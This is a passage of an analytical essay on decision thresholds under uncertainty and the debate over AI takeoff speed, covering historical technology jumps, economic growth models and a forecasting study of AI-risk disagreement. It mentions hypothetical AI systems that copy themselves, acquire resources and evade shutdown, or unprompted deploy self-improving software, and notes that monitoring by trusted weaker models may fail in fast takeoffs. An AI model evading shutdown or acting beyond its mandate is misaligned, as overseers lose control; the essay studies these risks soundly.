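Odds of guilt > cost of a wrongful conviction / cost of a wrongful acquittal

If a wrongful conviction is ten times worse than a wrongful acquittal, the odds of guilt must exceed 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%, to justify convicting. If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they may be in a civil case, the threshold is 50%.

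The threshold for precautions follows from the same rule. In the example, preparing for a disaster that never comes wastes 1. Failing to prepare for one that does come loses 49, which is the 50 that preparation would have averted minus the 1 it would have used. Preparing is therefore justified when the odds of disaster exceed 1 to 49, the same 2% threshold as before. The rule sets a high threshold for criminal convictions because wrongly convicting is the worse mistake, and a low one for small precautions because wrongly doing nothing is worse.

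Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on the opposite side from Price, but they could accept this calculation. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they stress that restrictions on AI do harm and that the harm falls unevenly, for example on people who would benefit from openly released models. If they are also right that restrictions would increase the risk, e is negative for a restriction, and no probability of disaster could justify it. Their disagreement with Price is therefore mostly about how much harm restrictions would do and whether they would work, two questions that Price's argument barely covers.

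DeKay (1996) showed in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* that a 91% threshold for conviction can produce any ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions, not just the ten to one that people might expect. The ratio depends on how many defendants are guilty and how well juries can tell the guilty from the innocent. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants, each 95% likely to be guilty on the evidence. A court with a 91% threshold convicts all of them, including about 50 innocent people, and acquits nobody who is guilty.

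A long list of disasters that never happened is not enough to show that the precautions were a mistake. If a government used a 2% threshold for preparing and faced a hundred separate dangers, each with a 3% chance of happening, it would prepare for all of them, and about 97 of the preparations would turn out to be unnecessary.

### Whether stakes should affect belief

Raising L lowers the threshold for acting but doesn't change p. People who insure a house don't become more confident that it will burn down. Someone who says a fast takeoff would be so dangerous that we should assume it will happen has confused the burden of proof for acting with the burden of proof for believing.

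The philosopher of science Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't keep value judgments out of the decision to accept a hypothesis. No evidence verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

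Philosophers now call this the problem of inductive risk. If a scientific panel announced that there will be no fast takeoff, for example, governments might act on it. On Rudner's view, the panel should therefore demand more evidence for that statement than for an equally uncertain one that nobody will act on.

One answer is that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide whether that is enough. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and so must still decide whether the evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, defended reporting probabilities with an example about polio vaccine. Tests make it very probable that a batch contains no active virus. That probability might be high enough for a vet to inoculate a pet monkey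 but too low for a doctor to inoculate a child. If a scientist only accepts or rejects the batch, either the vet or the doctor gets bad advice, whereas both can use a probability. Jeffrey added that it is not a scientist's job to accept hypotheses, including hypotheses about probabilities. He admitted that this was a strange picture of science, since physics textbooks state laws without probabilities.

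Jeffrey's approach suits takeoff speed better, because many decisions depend on the same forecast. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of disaster is enough to justify preparing but not halting, so a panel that could only "accept" or "reject" the prediction of disaster would mislead somebody. Rudner is still right that values affect some choices, such as how long the panel should look for mistakes before it publishes the 10% figure. The danger of a fast takeoff is a reason to check the forecast carefully, but it isn't evidence that the true figure is higher.

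People who distrust all such forecasts might prefer a rule that needs no probabilities. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed minimax, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. If the precautions in the example halve the loss, the worst-case loss is 100 for doing nothing, 51 for preparing and 70 for halting. Someone following minimax would therefore prepare, even if the chance of disaster were one in a billion. Jeffrey objected that the rule treats nature as an opponent trying to do as much harm as possible. He allowed that maximum caution is sometimes wise, but thought nobody had worked out when. Critics make a similar objection to some versions of the precautionary principle.

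### Pascal's mugging

Keeping the probabilities creates a different problem. If the possible loss is large enough, the threshold C/(eL) falls below any probability, however tiny. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines an unarmed mugger who claims to have magic powers and offers Blaise Pascal extra days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days. That makes the offer worth an expected 100 days, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

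Someone who applied the threshold formula without limit could be talked into halting AI on equally flimsy grounds if the story involved enough future lives. Ignoring very small probabilities would prevent this, but it has drawbacks too. Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory recommends giving up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of something enormously better. A timid theory permits passing up an arbitrarily large possible gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. A non-transitive theory denies that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

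A series of trades shows why it is hard to stop large rewards from outweighing small probabilities. Suppose a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. Someone offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives a hundred years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each swap looks worth making, but after 10,000 of them the chance of getting any extra life is about 1 in 22,000. To avoid this, the person has to refuse some swap that multiplies the reward by ten and barely lowers the chance of getting it. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool*, concludes that decision theory fails when the values are huge, and that people can sometimes set it aside without being irrational.

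The dispute about AI mostly involves much larger probabilities. Price grants that Pascal's mugging is a reasonable worry, but replies that the claimed chances of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". Yudkowsky, who coined the name "Pascal's mugging", argued in the 2009 post *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* that the size of the payoff isn't the flaw in Pascal's wager, and that a large payoff doesn't by itself make the probability small. The 2% threshold for preparing, for instance, came from a loss only a hundred times the cost of preparation. To dismiss a precaution like that as a Pascal's mugging, sceptics first have to argue that the risk is minute. A sceptic can think the risk is far below 1% and still agree that 1% would be too high.

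The problem returns for individuals. In the dialogue *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint, citing plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic, though minuscule, chances that everyday actions will affect it. This kind of mugging is possible even if p, the chance of disaster, is 10%, because e can still be tiny. If one person's donation would avert a trillionth of the loss, the case for giving it still rests on multiplying a minute number by a vast one. A government or a leading AI company is in a different position, since its decisions could plausibly change the outcome by whole percentage points.

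### The costs of delay

People who oppose a halt can point to large losses that it could cause. It would delay any medicines that AI would help discover, and other disasters could happen in the meantime. Suppose the halt in the example would last ten years and add a 5% chance of an equally bad disaster from another cause, such as an engineered pandemic. The expected loss from the halt would then rise from 20 to 25, and the threshold for justifying it would rise from 40% to 50%.

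Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, tries to estimate how the value of the future depends on timing. It compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, excluding cases in which AI takes over. On its estimates, the future is worth 30–50% more if the date is 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a small group is less likely to seize extreme power. The future is also worth 55–90% more if the date is 2035 rather than 2045, because a long wait would give authoritarian governments more influence and mean more years of exposure to pandemics and great-power war before superintelligence could help prevent them.

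If this is roughly right, a short delay might do more good than harm even if there were no risk of AI takeover. A twenty-year delay would need a much stronger case. But the estimates depend on contestable political judgments, and a world in which AI happens to arrive late may differ a good deal from one in which governments hold it back. The estimates are more useful as a reminder that advocates and opponents of a pause should say how long they think it would last.

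### Which takeoff to plan for

Stakes also affect how people should divide their effort between possible futures. In an essay for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend aiming present-day safety research mainly at fast takeoffs, even for people who think a gradual one more likely. In a gradual takeoff, many more people would see the danger, and they might do hundreds of times as much safety research as had been done until then. They would also know what kind of AI they faced. Work done now matters more in a fast takeoff because that later research would not arrive to add to it.

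Suppose that each doubling of total safety research is equally valuable, and that the total will reach 10 units before a fast takeoff or 1,000 before a gradual one. One more unit is then worth about a hundred times as much in the fast case, so a researcher who must choose between the two should work on fast takeoff if its probability is above about 1%. Even if everyone in a laboratory works on fast takeoff, that is therefore no evidence that they expect one.

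This reasoning fails if almost nothing useful can be done about a fast takeoff. If preparation would avert only 1% of the loss instead of half, the probability of a fast takeoff needed to justify preparing rises from 2% to 100%. One reason to worry about this, according to Forethought, is that the most promising defences against takeover use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor and train stronger ones, and these defences work less well when capabilities rise quickly.

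Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, notes that effort may achieve more in worlds where the chances of success are already better. This is true if the chance of success follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as effort increases, because a little extra effort then adds about thirteen times as much to a 50% chance as to a 2% chance. Delaney is writing about when advanced AI will arrive, and still leans towards planning for earlier dates than one expects. In the discussion under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's essay, one reply to a similar objection was that the objection should change the conclusion only modestly, because nobody knows how hard the safety problem is. If the problem turned out to be fairly easy, a small amount of early work could be decisive even in a fast takeoff.

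The answer may also depend on what a person can contribute. Forethought thinks that researchers who can start immediately should probably focus on scenarios where AI research is automated soon, but that funders should look further ahead, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord make an exception for choices that could affect the speed of takeoff. Their example is AI modelled closely on the brain, which might be harder to understand and control than other designs. Anyone who assumed a fast takeoff would want to avoid it. But a system that is hard to understand may also be less able to improve itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think this advantage might be large enough to make the brain-like design the better choice.

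## Which past cases set the default

A decision threshold is of little use without a probability to compare with it, and most estimates of the probability of a fast takeoff start from past cases. Forecasters call these cases a reference class, and the choice of class largely determines the default. If AI belongs with twenty ordinary technologies, one of which advanced in a sudden jump, the starting probability of a jump is about 5%, and reaching even odds takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19. If AI belongs with the arrival of new kinds of general intelligence, the only earlier case is our own species, which many people regard as a jump.

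Both choices are defensible, since AI is a technology and also a kind of intelligence. Christiano and Yudkowsky faced this problem in September 2021, when they argued about takeoff speed in a series of online conversations. They agreed on many of the historical facts but not on which past cases resemble AI.

### Jumps in the history of technology

Researchers at AI Impacts looked for technologies that had advanced much more abruptly than the earlier trend suggested, to provide a baseline for AI. They published the results in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). They gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching for images of abrupt-looking graphs (AI Impacts, 2019). They studied 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridges, explosives and chess programs.

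The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. They counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred years "large". They called a jump "robust" if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

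The study found 88 jumps, of which 39 were large and 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14, including an early Egyptian pyramid, the first two telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge and the first intercontinental missile. *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), by Katja Grace, one of the study's main authors, describes the ten events.

About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump, but this is not a base rate for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. They describe their figures as a loose upper bound. Large, robust jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.001 per trend per year, or about a 1% chance per trend in any particular decade. The same data can therefore make a jump look fairly common or very rare, depending on whether one asks if it will ever happen or if it will happen soon.

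The kind of measure makes an even bigger difference:

| What the trend measured | Example | Trends | Trends with a large jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product | Size of the largest ship | 16 | 11 (69%) |
| A technical feature | Brightness of artificial light | 8 | 3 (38%) |
| How well a product does its job | Cotton cleaned per person per day | 6 | 0 |
| Other | Total production of books | 8 | 1 (13%) |

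This pattern fits Christiano's argument that competition smooths progress on whatever many people are trying to improve. Some of the most dramatic jumps were in things few customers wanted. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

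Six trends is a small sample, though. Even if one in five such trends contained a large jump, there would be a 26% chance of finding none in six. The count of zero also seems to leave out two apparent jumps of over a thousand years of progress in early cotton gins, which AI Impacts thought could easily result from how little it knew about such old machines.

The size of a jump also depends on what sort of growth people expected. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the size of British warships had been growing roughly hyperbolically, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

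Gradual progress can also cause a jump when it crosses a threshold. Aeroplanes became faster from 1903 onwards, but this did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one first crossed without stopping. It was about four times as fast as the best passenger ships, a jump equal to about 350 years of progress at the earlier rate. Someone who had followed the speed and range of aircraft could have predicted this. AI might similarly improve for years at parts of the research process, and then make a large difference once it could do the whole process without people.

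The record within AI is mixed. AI Impacts found no jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018. It also found none in image recognition from AlexNet, an influential 2012 neural network, though it had only two years of earlier results for comparison. Go programs did make a jump of about that size, by Christiano's estimate in the 2021 conversations. He estimated that they had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year and that DeepMind's AlphaZero was about 3,200 points stronger than a program from 2012. That is 16 years of progress in about five, or a jump of 11 years, which he adjusted to about ten. He attributed the jump to how little anyone had previously invested in Go.

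### Nuclear weapons

Over about a thousand years, explosives improved from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled about seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

Yudkowsky uses nuclear weapons to show that a slightly worse version of a technology can have almost no effect. In a chain reaction, each atom that splits causes some average number of others to split. After 10,000 rounds, the reaction shrinks to less than 0.01% of its original size if that number is 0.999, but grows about 22,000-fold if it is 1.001. Yudkowsky thinks self-improving AI could have a similar threshold, with hardly any time between a system that improves itself poorly and one that does so extremely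 well.

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander doubts the comparison between AI and a nuclear chain reaction. Below the threshold, a chain reaction dies out because it loses neutrons, but an AI that makes a small improvement to itself keeps it. Any AI that can keep improving itself is already above the threshold in some sense, so the question is how fast it improves. AI Impacts points out that the atomic bomb's jump in power came mainly from the enormous gap between chemical and nuclear energy, not from the chain reaction itself. Someone who uses the bomb as a precedent therefore needs to say what the corresponding gap in AI would be.

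Gradualists can point to the cost of nuclear weapons. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, observes that energy per dollar may be a better measure of progress if the aim is to destroy things cheaply. An early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to make, or $111,000 including development. A ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920. The comparison somewhat favours TNT, since its price leaves out the rest of the bomb, but there is no sign of a jump of thousands of years of progress.

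Christiano argues in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* that there were unusually good reasons to expect nuclear weapons to bring an abrupt change, because physics offers only a few kinds of energy and making a nuclear weapon weaker doesn't make it much cheaper. Even so, he estimated that the weapons took about four years to develop and another four to substantially surpass conventional explosives. He thought a four-year lead would have been decisive in war. Commenters disagreed, pointing out that the United States had a monopoly from July 1945 to August 1949 but lacked enough bombs and fast enough bombers to dominate the Soviet Union.

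Nuclear weapons show that a jump can happen in an important technology with massive investment behind it, but one case is weak evidence of how often to expect this. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who took part in the 2021 discussions, suggested that someone in 1800 might have given a low probability, such as 5%, to a new bomb having effects far beyond those of earlier ones, and then raised it on learning that the bomb relied on entirely new physics. Shah also started from about 5% for AI, but saw no similar reason to raise it.

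### Economic history

A jump in one technology doesn't necessarily change how fast the whole economy grows, so for evidence about overall growth, both sides turn to estimates of world output. Hanson's *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998) divides two million years of these estimates into periods of hunting, farming and industry. Output grew at a roughly constant percentage rate within each period, but about a hundred times faster in each new period than in the one before. According to Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Hanson's paper is the main attempt to examine whether a still faster period could follow.

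Hanson estimates that world output now doubles about every fifteen years, so another hundredfold acceleration would make it double about every eight weeks. Each earlier growth mode increased output by a factor of a few hundred before it ended. A factor of 300 is about eight doublings, which take roughly 120 years at the present speed, so another mode might replace the industrial one within a century or so. Hanson wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" this, which is fair because three modes provide just two transitions.

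The transition to farming was also sharper than the transition to industry, because farming largely replaced hunting, whereas industry worked alongside farming. This difference matters for Christiano's economic test. Suppose a new AI sector begins at 1% of the economy, can replace everything else, and doubles every eight weeks. It matches the old economy after about a year, so total output doubles in a year without first having doubled over four years. If the AI sector instead depended on the old economy for materials and labour, the old economy would limit its growth, and a four-year doubling could come first.

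In work for Open Philanthropy, David Roodman fitted a single accelerating curve to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. His model lets growth speed up as the economy gets larger, and it includes random shocks to represent events such as plagues and wars. In simulations starting from 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Roodman does not believe output can become infinite. He concludes that a system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and could collapse as well as explode.

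An economic explosion of this kind would not be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. On the smooth version of Roodman's curve, a four-year doubling of output begins about twelve years before the explosion date, and the first one-year doubling begins about three years before it. So someone who treats accelerating growth as normal can still have gradual takeoff as their default.

| How someone reads the past | What it suggests if the pattern continues |
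|---|---|
| Growth of a few percent a year for two centuries | Output doubles every few decades |
| A series of growth modes, each much faster than the last | Output may double in weeks or days after another transition |
| One accelerating curve since 10,000 BC | Growth explodes around 2047 |

Roodman tested his curve by fitting it only to the data before a given date and then simulating later growth. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also surprisingly high. The four figures since 1990 were surprisingly low. The industrial revolution was therefore more abrupt than the single curve implies, and recent growth has been slower and steadier. Hanson's separate growth modes fit both findings better than the single curve does.

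AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear whether to focus on the long acceleration or the recent stagnation. The figures from before 1800 are also very rough, since they are mostly population estimates multiplied by a subsistence income. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, apparently Roodman, admits that the data are so bad that advanced mathematics may add little to a verbal debate, and warns that any curve will fit history if its author can dismiss every departure from it as error. The long record shows that growth has accelerated before, but it is too rough to predict when the next acceleration is due.

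### Human evolution

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, objected in 2021 to giving much weight to the record of technology in general. He argued that general intelligence had already taken over the world once, so the history of steam engines and telescopes was irrelevant. He compared relying on that history to worrying, while inside a bookshop, that most shops do not sell books.

The case Alexander and Yudkowsky have in mind is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. The two lines separated about seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. Alexander notes that the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and the step from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to mathematics and spaceships. Yudkowsky argues that chimpanzees have at least 95% of what makes a human brain work but much less than 10% of humans'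 effect on the world. An AI could likewise be nearly as well designed as its successor but have almost none of the successor's impact.

Christiano's reply that evolution was never selecting for science rests on the general point that evolution gradually improves what it selects for, but other abilities can change very quickly as a side effect. Alexander compares this to a company that makes brilliant products for years without a sales department and then sets one up. Its sales would shoot up, but only because it had neglected something obvious. Christiano expects AI companies to find such easy gains early.

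Yudkowsky accepts that this might change the shape of progress, but he thinks we can still learn something about intelligence itself from the human case. Brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals turned out to be able to build nuclear plants. So a fairly small change in design can bring a very wide range of new abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for.

Christiano also pointed out a limit on how strongly the human case can support a fast takeoff. Suppose that intelligence normally improves smoothly when someone is trying to improve it, but that evolution had a one-in-three chance of producing an abrupt result anyway, because it was selecting for other things. The abrupt result is then at most three times as probable if intelligence naturally improves in jumps, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 3. A person who began with a 10% probability of a fast takeoff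 should end no higher than 25%. If the chance was only 5%, the ratio could be as high as 20 and the same person could reach 69%. Yudkowsky replied, in effect, that explanations invented to excuse an awkward case often deserve a low probability.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the biology. Christiano thought that humans differed from chimpanzees mostly in size and number of neurons, and that brains had already been growing unusually fast in primates and birds. Yudkowsky asked why, in that case, large dinosaurs had not become intelligent first, since a big brain would have been a relatively small burden for them. He concluded that early humans had better mental "software", which made extra neurons more worthwhile. Cotra, who also took part, suggested that intelligence might not have helped dinosaurs much. If Christiano is right, the human case looks more like steadily adding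 computing power and gives less reason to expect a sudden breakthrough.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo set out to criticise Christiano's reply, but moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. That seems about right, because human evolution is a single, undirected case. It shows that a small change to a mind can have enormous effects, but the argument for expecting the same from AI depends on how closely AI engineering resembles evolution.

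### Reference class tennis

Alexander calls this kind of exchange "reference class tennis", an old term for trading analogies. One side says AI will be slow because the industrial revolution was slow, and the other says it will be fast because the atomic bomb was fast. He parodies the exchange by adding that AI will be slow because it has a hard case like a turtle, and fast because it is dangerous like a tiger.

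In their 2021 conversations, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued repeatedly about which past technologies AI should be compared to. Christiano compared it to computers, ships, semiconductors and most other inventions, and told Yudkowsky that his view amounted to saying that AI would be like nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky added the Wright brothers' aeroplane, Bitcoin and AlphaGo as comparisons, and complained that people who like smooth graphs can always find an industry that has one. Christiano answered that the Wright brothers' aeroplane needed many improvements before it mattered much, and that this was why so few people had been working on aeroplanes. He saw AI as an industry growing in an increasingly predictable way, while Yudkowsky expected the decisive system to be more like a single invention.

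In the discussion that followed, one critic pointed out a weakness in Christiano's position. Christiano says that jumps happen in fields where few people work, but a field can be defined as narrowly as anyone likes. Few people were working on powered aeroplanes in 1903, though many were interested in flight, including balloons and airships. If a small team achieved a fast takeoff with a new technique, a gradualist could say afterwards that hardly anyone had been working on that technique.

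Christiano replied that the same could be said of fusion reactors, solar panels, rockets or any other goal. If unpredictable new techniques often caused jumps in valuable fields, the histories of those fields should contain many jumps, but he thought jumps were rare. This is a good answer because it turns a dispute about definitions into one that people can settle by counting jumps. In AI Impacts' collection, large and robust jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's progress on average, even though the researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain them.

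But counting jumps can miss a change in the rate of progress, which is closer to what a takeoff would be. The record temperature for superconductors rose by about 0.4 degrees a year until a discovery in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. A base rate for jumps is also weak evidence of how AI would develop once it was doing the research itself, because no earlier technology could do that.

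In this discussion Christiano gave a 10–20% chance even to the more extreme kind of future Yudkowsky imagined. Someone who starts at 15% would reach even odds after seeing evidence only about six times as likely if that future is coming than if it isn't. The two men's choice of cases therefore separated them less than their tone suggested.

### Making the choice less arbitrary

People can limit reference class tennis by naming their reference class, and how they will measure it, before they know the result. Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen a measure of Go strength with hindsight to make AlphaGo look predictable. Christiano could reply that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. The result for takeoff speed is not yet known, so people can still write down which cases they would count and what would make them drop the class.

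The rule for choosing past cases should be clear enough that a stranger could assemble the same list, including the failures. One participant in the 2021 discussion made this point about start-ups. A few grow astonishingly fast, but to show how unusual that is, the average has to include all the start-ups that went nowhere.

A reference class should also predict cases that its author did not use to choose it. Roodman tested his model of economic growth this way, by hiding the later data, and found two faults in it. Researchers could test a rule for choosing technologies by applying it only to what people knew in 1940, say, and checking whether it picks out nuclear weapons and excludes most other projects. Grace lists four features that might explain the nuclear jump: a new physical phenomenon, massive investment, late discovery that the weapon was possible, and a threshold in how it works.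 If technologies with those features jumped more often than others, it would be worth checking how many of the features AI has.

It is hard to test views on takeoff speed with predictions about the near future. Alexander remarks that Christiano expected steady growth and Yudkowsky expected the same until everyone suddenly died, and these look identical until the end. Christiano and Yudkowsky did eventually bet on whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Yudkowsky thought a little more likely. But when two views assign similar probabilities to an event, a bet on it gives little evidence for either. If one view gives the event a 20% chance and the other gives it 10%, its occurrence favors the first by a likelihood ratio of only 2.

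Nobody has to rely on one class, either. Suppose a forecaster gives a weight of 60% to ordinary technologies, which suggest a 5% chance of a fast takeoff, 30% to economic history, which suggests 10%, and 10% to human evolution, which suggests 50%. The combined estimate is:

0.6 × 5% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.1 × 50% = 11%

Evolution has the least weight of the three classes but contributes nearly half of the 11% estimate. A critic who thinks 11% is too high therefore knows to ask why evolution has a weight of a tenth and not a hundredth. Using a hundredth would lower the estimate to about 7% if the other two classes kept their proportions.

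## What studies of the disagreement found about intuitions

The historical record does not settle how much weight estimates of takeoff speed should give to human evolution or to the history of technology, so people choose the weights partly by intuition. Two research teams have studied the role of such intuitions in the wider debate about AI risk. One had people who disagreed debate each other for two months, and the other used language models to analyze what podcast guests had said over eight years. Both teams focused more on the risk of disaster than on takeoff speed, but speed was an important part of both disagreements.

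### Two months of argument

AI experts and skilled forecasters failed to persuade each other in the 2022 tournament on the risk of extinction. Some critics suggested that the two sides had not talked enough or had not understood each other. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with a smaller project that included much more discussion. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* and in a later journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

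Eleven of the participants were sceptics, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. Nine were superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events, and two were experts. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were researchers in AI safety and related subjects whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The participants debated on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, in which they had to summarise each other's views.

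The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median forecast at the start | Median forecast at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Some of this small change had nothing to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. At the start, moving from the sceptics' median to the concerned group's would have taken evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 333. By the end, the ratio needed was still about 208.

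When the project ended, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group described the other's case much as the other group did, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The sceptics could explain why AI systems with very different goals might all try to acquire resources, and the concerned participants could explain why it would be hard to kill every human.

### Disagreement about how soon

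The two groups agreed about more than their forecasts for 2100 suggest. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by then, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. They also gave similar chances that AI would do severe harm at some point in the next thousand years, such as causing extinction, halving the population or making most people's lives miserable. But they expected the harm at very different times:

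| Period | Chance of severe harm, concerned median | Chance of severe harm, sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

The organisers also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The median answer was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. Sceptics argued that a long tail of important tasks would still require people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might decide not to deploy the most powerful systems.

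This is close to a disagreement about takeoff speed, though AI could remain far more capable than people for centuries without displacing them. One commenter on the study found the question hard to interpret, because it might cover a future in which people willingly follow the advice of AI systems that serve them well.

A question about economic growth relates more closely to takeoff speed. The concerned group gave a median probability of 43% that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070. At that rate, output doubles in about five years. The sceptics' median was 2%, and their highest estimate, 11.2%, was below the concerned group's lowest, 15%. But participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean for the risk, so agreeing on speed would not have settled their disagreement about danger. Across both groups, ten thought it would make a catastrophe more likely,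 eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took rapid growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, while others thought it would show that people could control powerful AI well enough to profit from it.

### What would change their minds

Participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising ones into forecasting questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high the risk of catastrophe would be if it happened. These are the medians for three of the events:

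| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event, concerned | Chance of the event, sceptics | Risk if it happens, concerned | Risk if it happens, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| The computing power needed for the best results in a major area of AI falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 2% | 32% | 0.3% |
| An AI, without being asked, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI | 10% | 2% | 30% | 0.2% |

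The best crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair of participants. One put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and the other at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If the testers found these abilities, the two expected to move to 0.22% and 30.5%, so the gap would grow to about 30.3 points. If the testers did not, the two expected to be at about 0.2% and 19.4%, and the gap would shrink to 19.2 points. A compromise between their forecasts makes the finding about 22% likely, so the expected gap is:

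0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

The best crux would close only about 5% of the gap. Most of that would come from the concerned participant, who would worry less if several more years passed without a dangerous finding.

Arithmetic partly explains such a small figure. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to have later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone at 0.1% can therefore assign at most a 10% chance to seeing evidence that would raise their estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. So the low figure doesn't mean that the sceptics were ignoring evidence. If the testers found those abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 10. That is a substantial update, though far short of a ratio of 333.

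The 100-fold fall in computing power is the closest of these events to a fast takeoff, because both groups saw it as a sign that AI had learned to improve itself. It would close only about 1.4% of the gap for a typical pair. Even if it happened, the median sceptic would put the risk at just 0.3%, so evidence of very rapid progress alone would not persuade the sceptics that AI was dangerous.

For each group, the most informative event before 2030 was a change of mind among people like themselves. The sceptics would learn most if the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk rose to 5% or more. The concerned group would learn most if at least three of five named safety researchers, including Christiano and Ngo, said they had halved their estimates of the risk. The median sceptic would not change their forecast in response to those researchers. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants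 were treating such changes as a sign that new evidence had appeared, which is more reasonable than following the crowd. But this makes a burden of proof very hard to meet, because each group would mainly trust its own experts' verdict.

### Which claim is extraordinary

Sceptics also tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which made a rapid end to humanity seem unlikely to them. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents.

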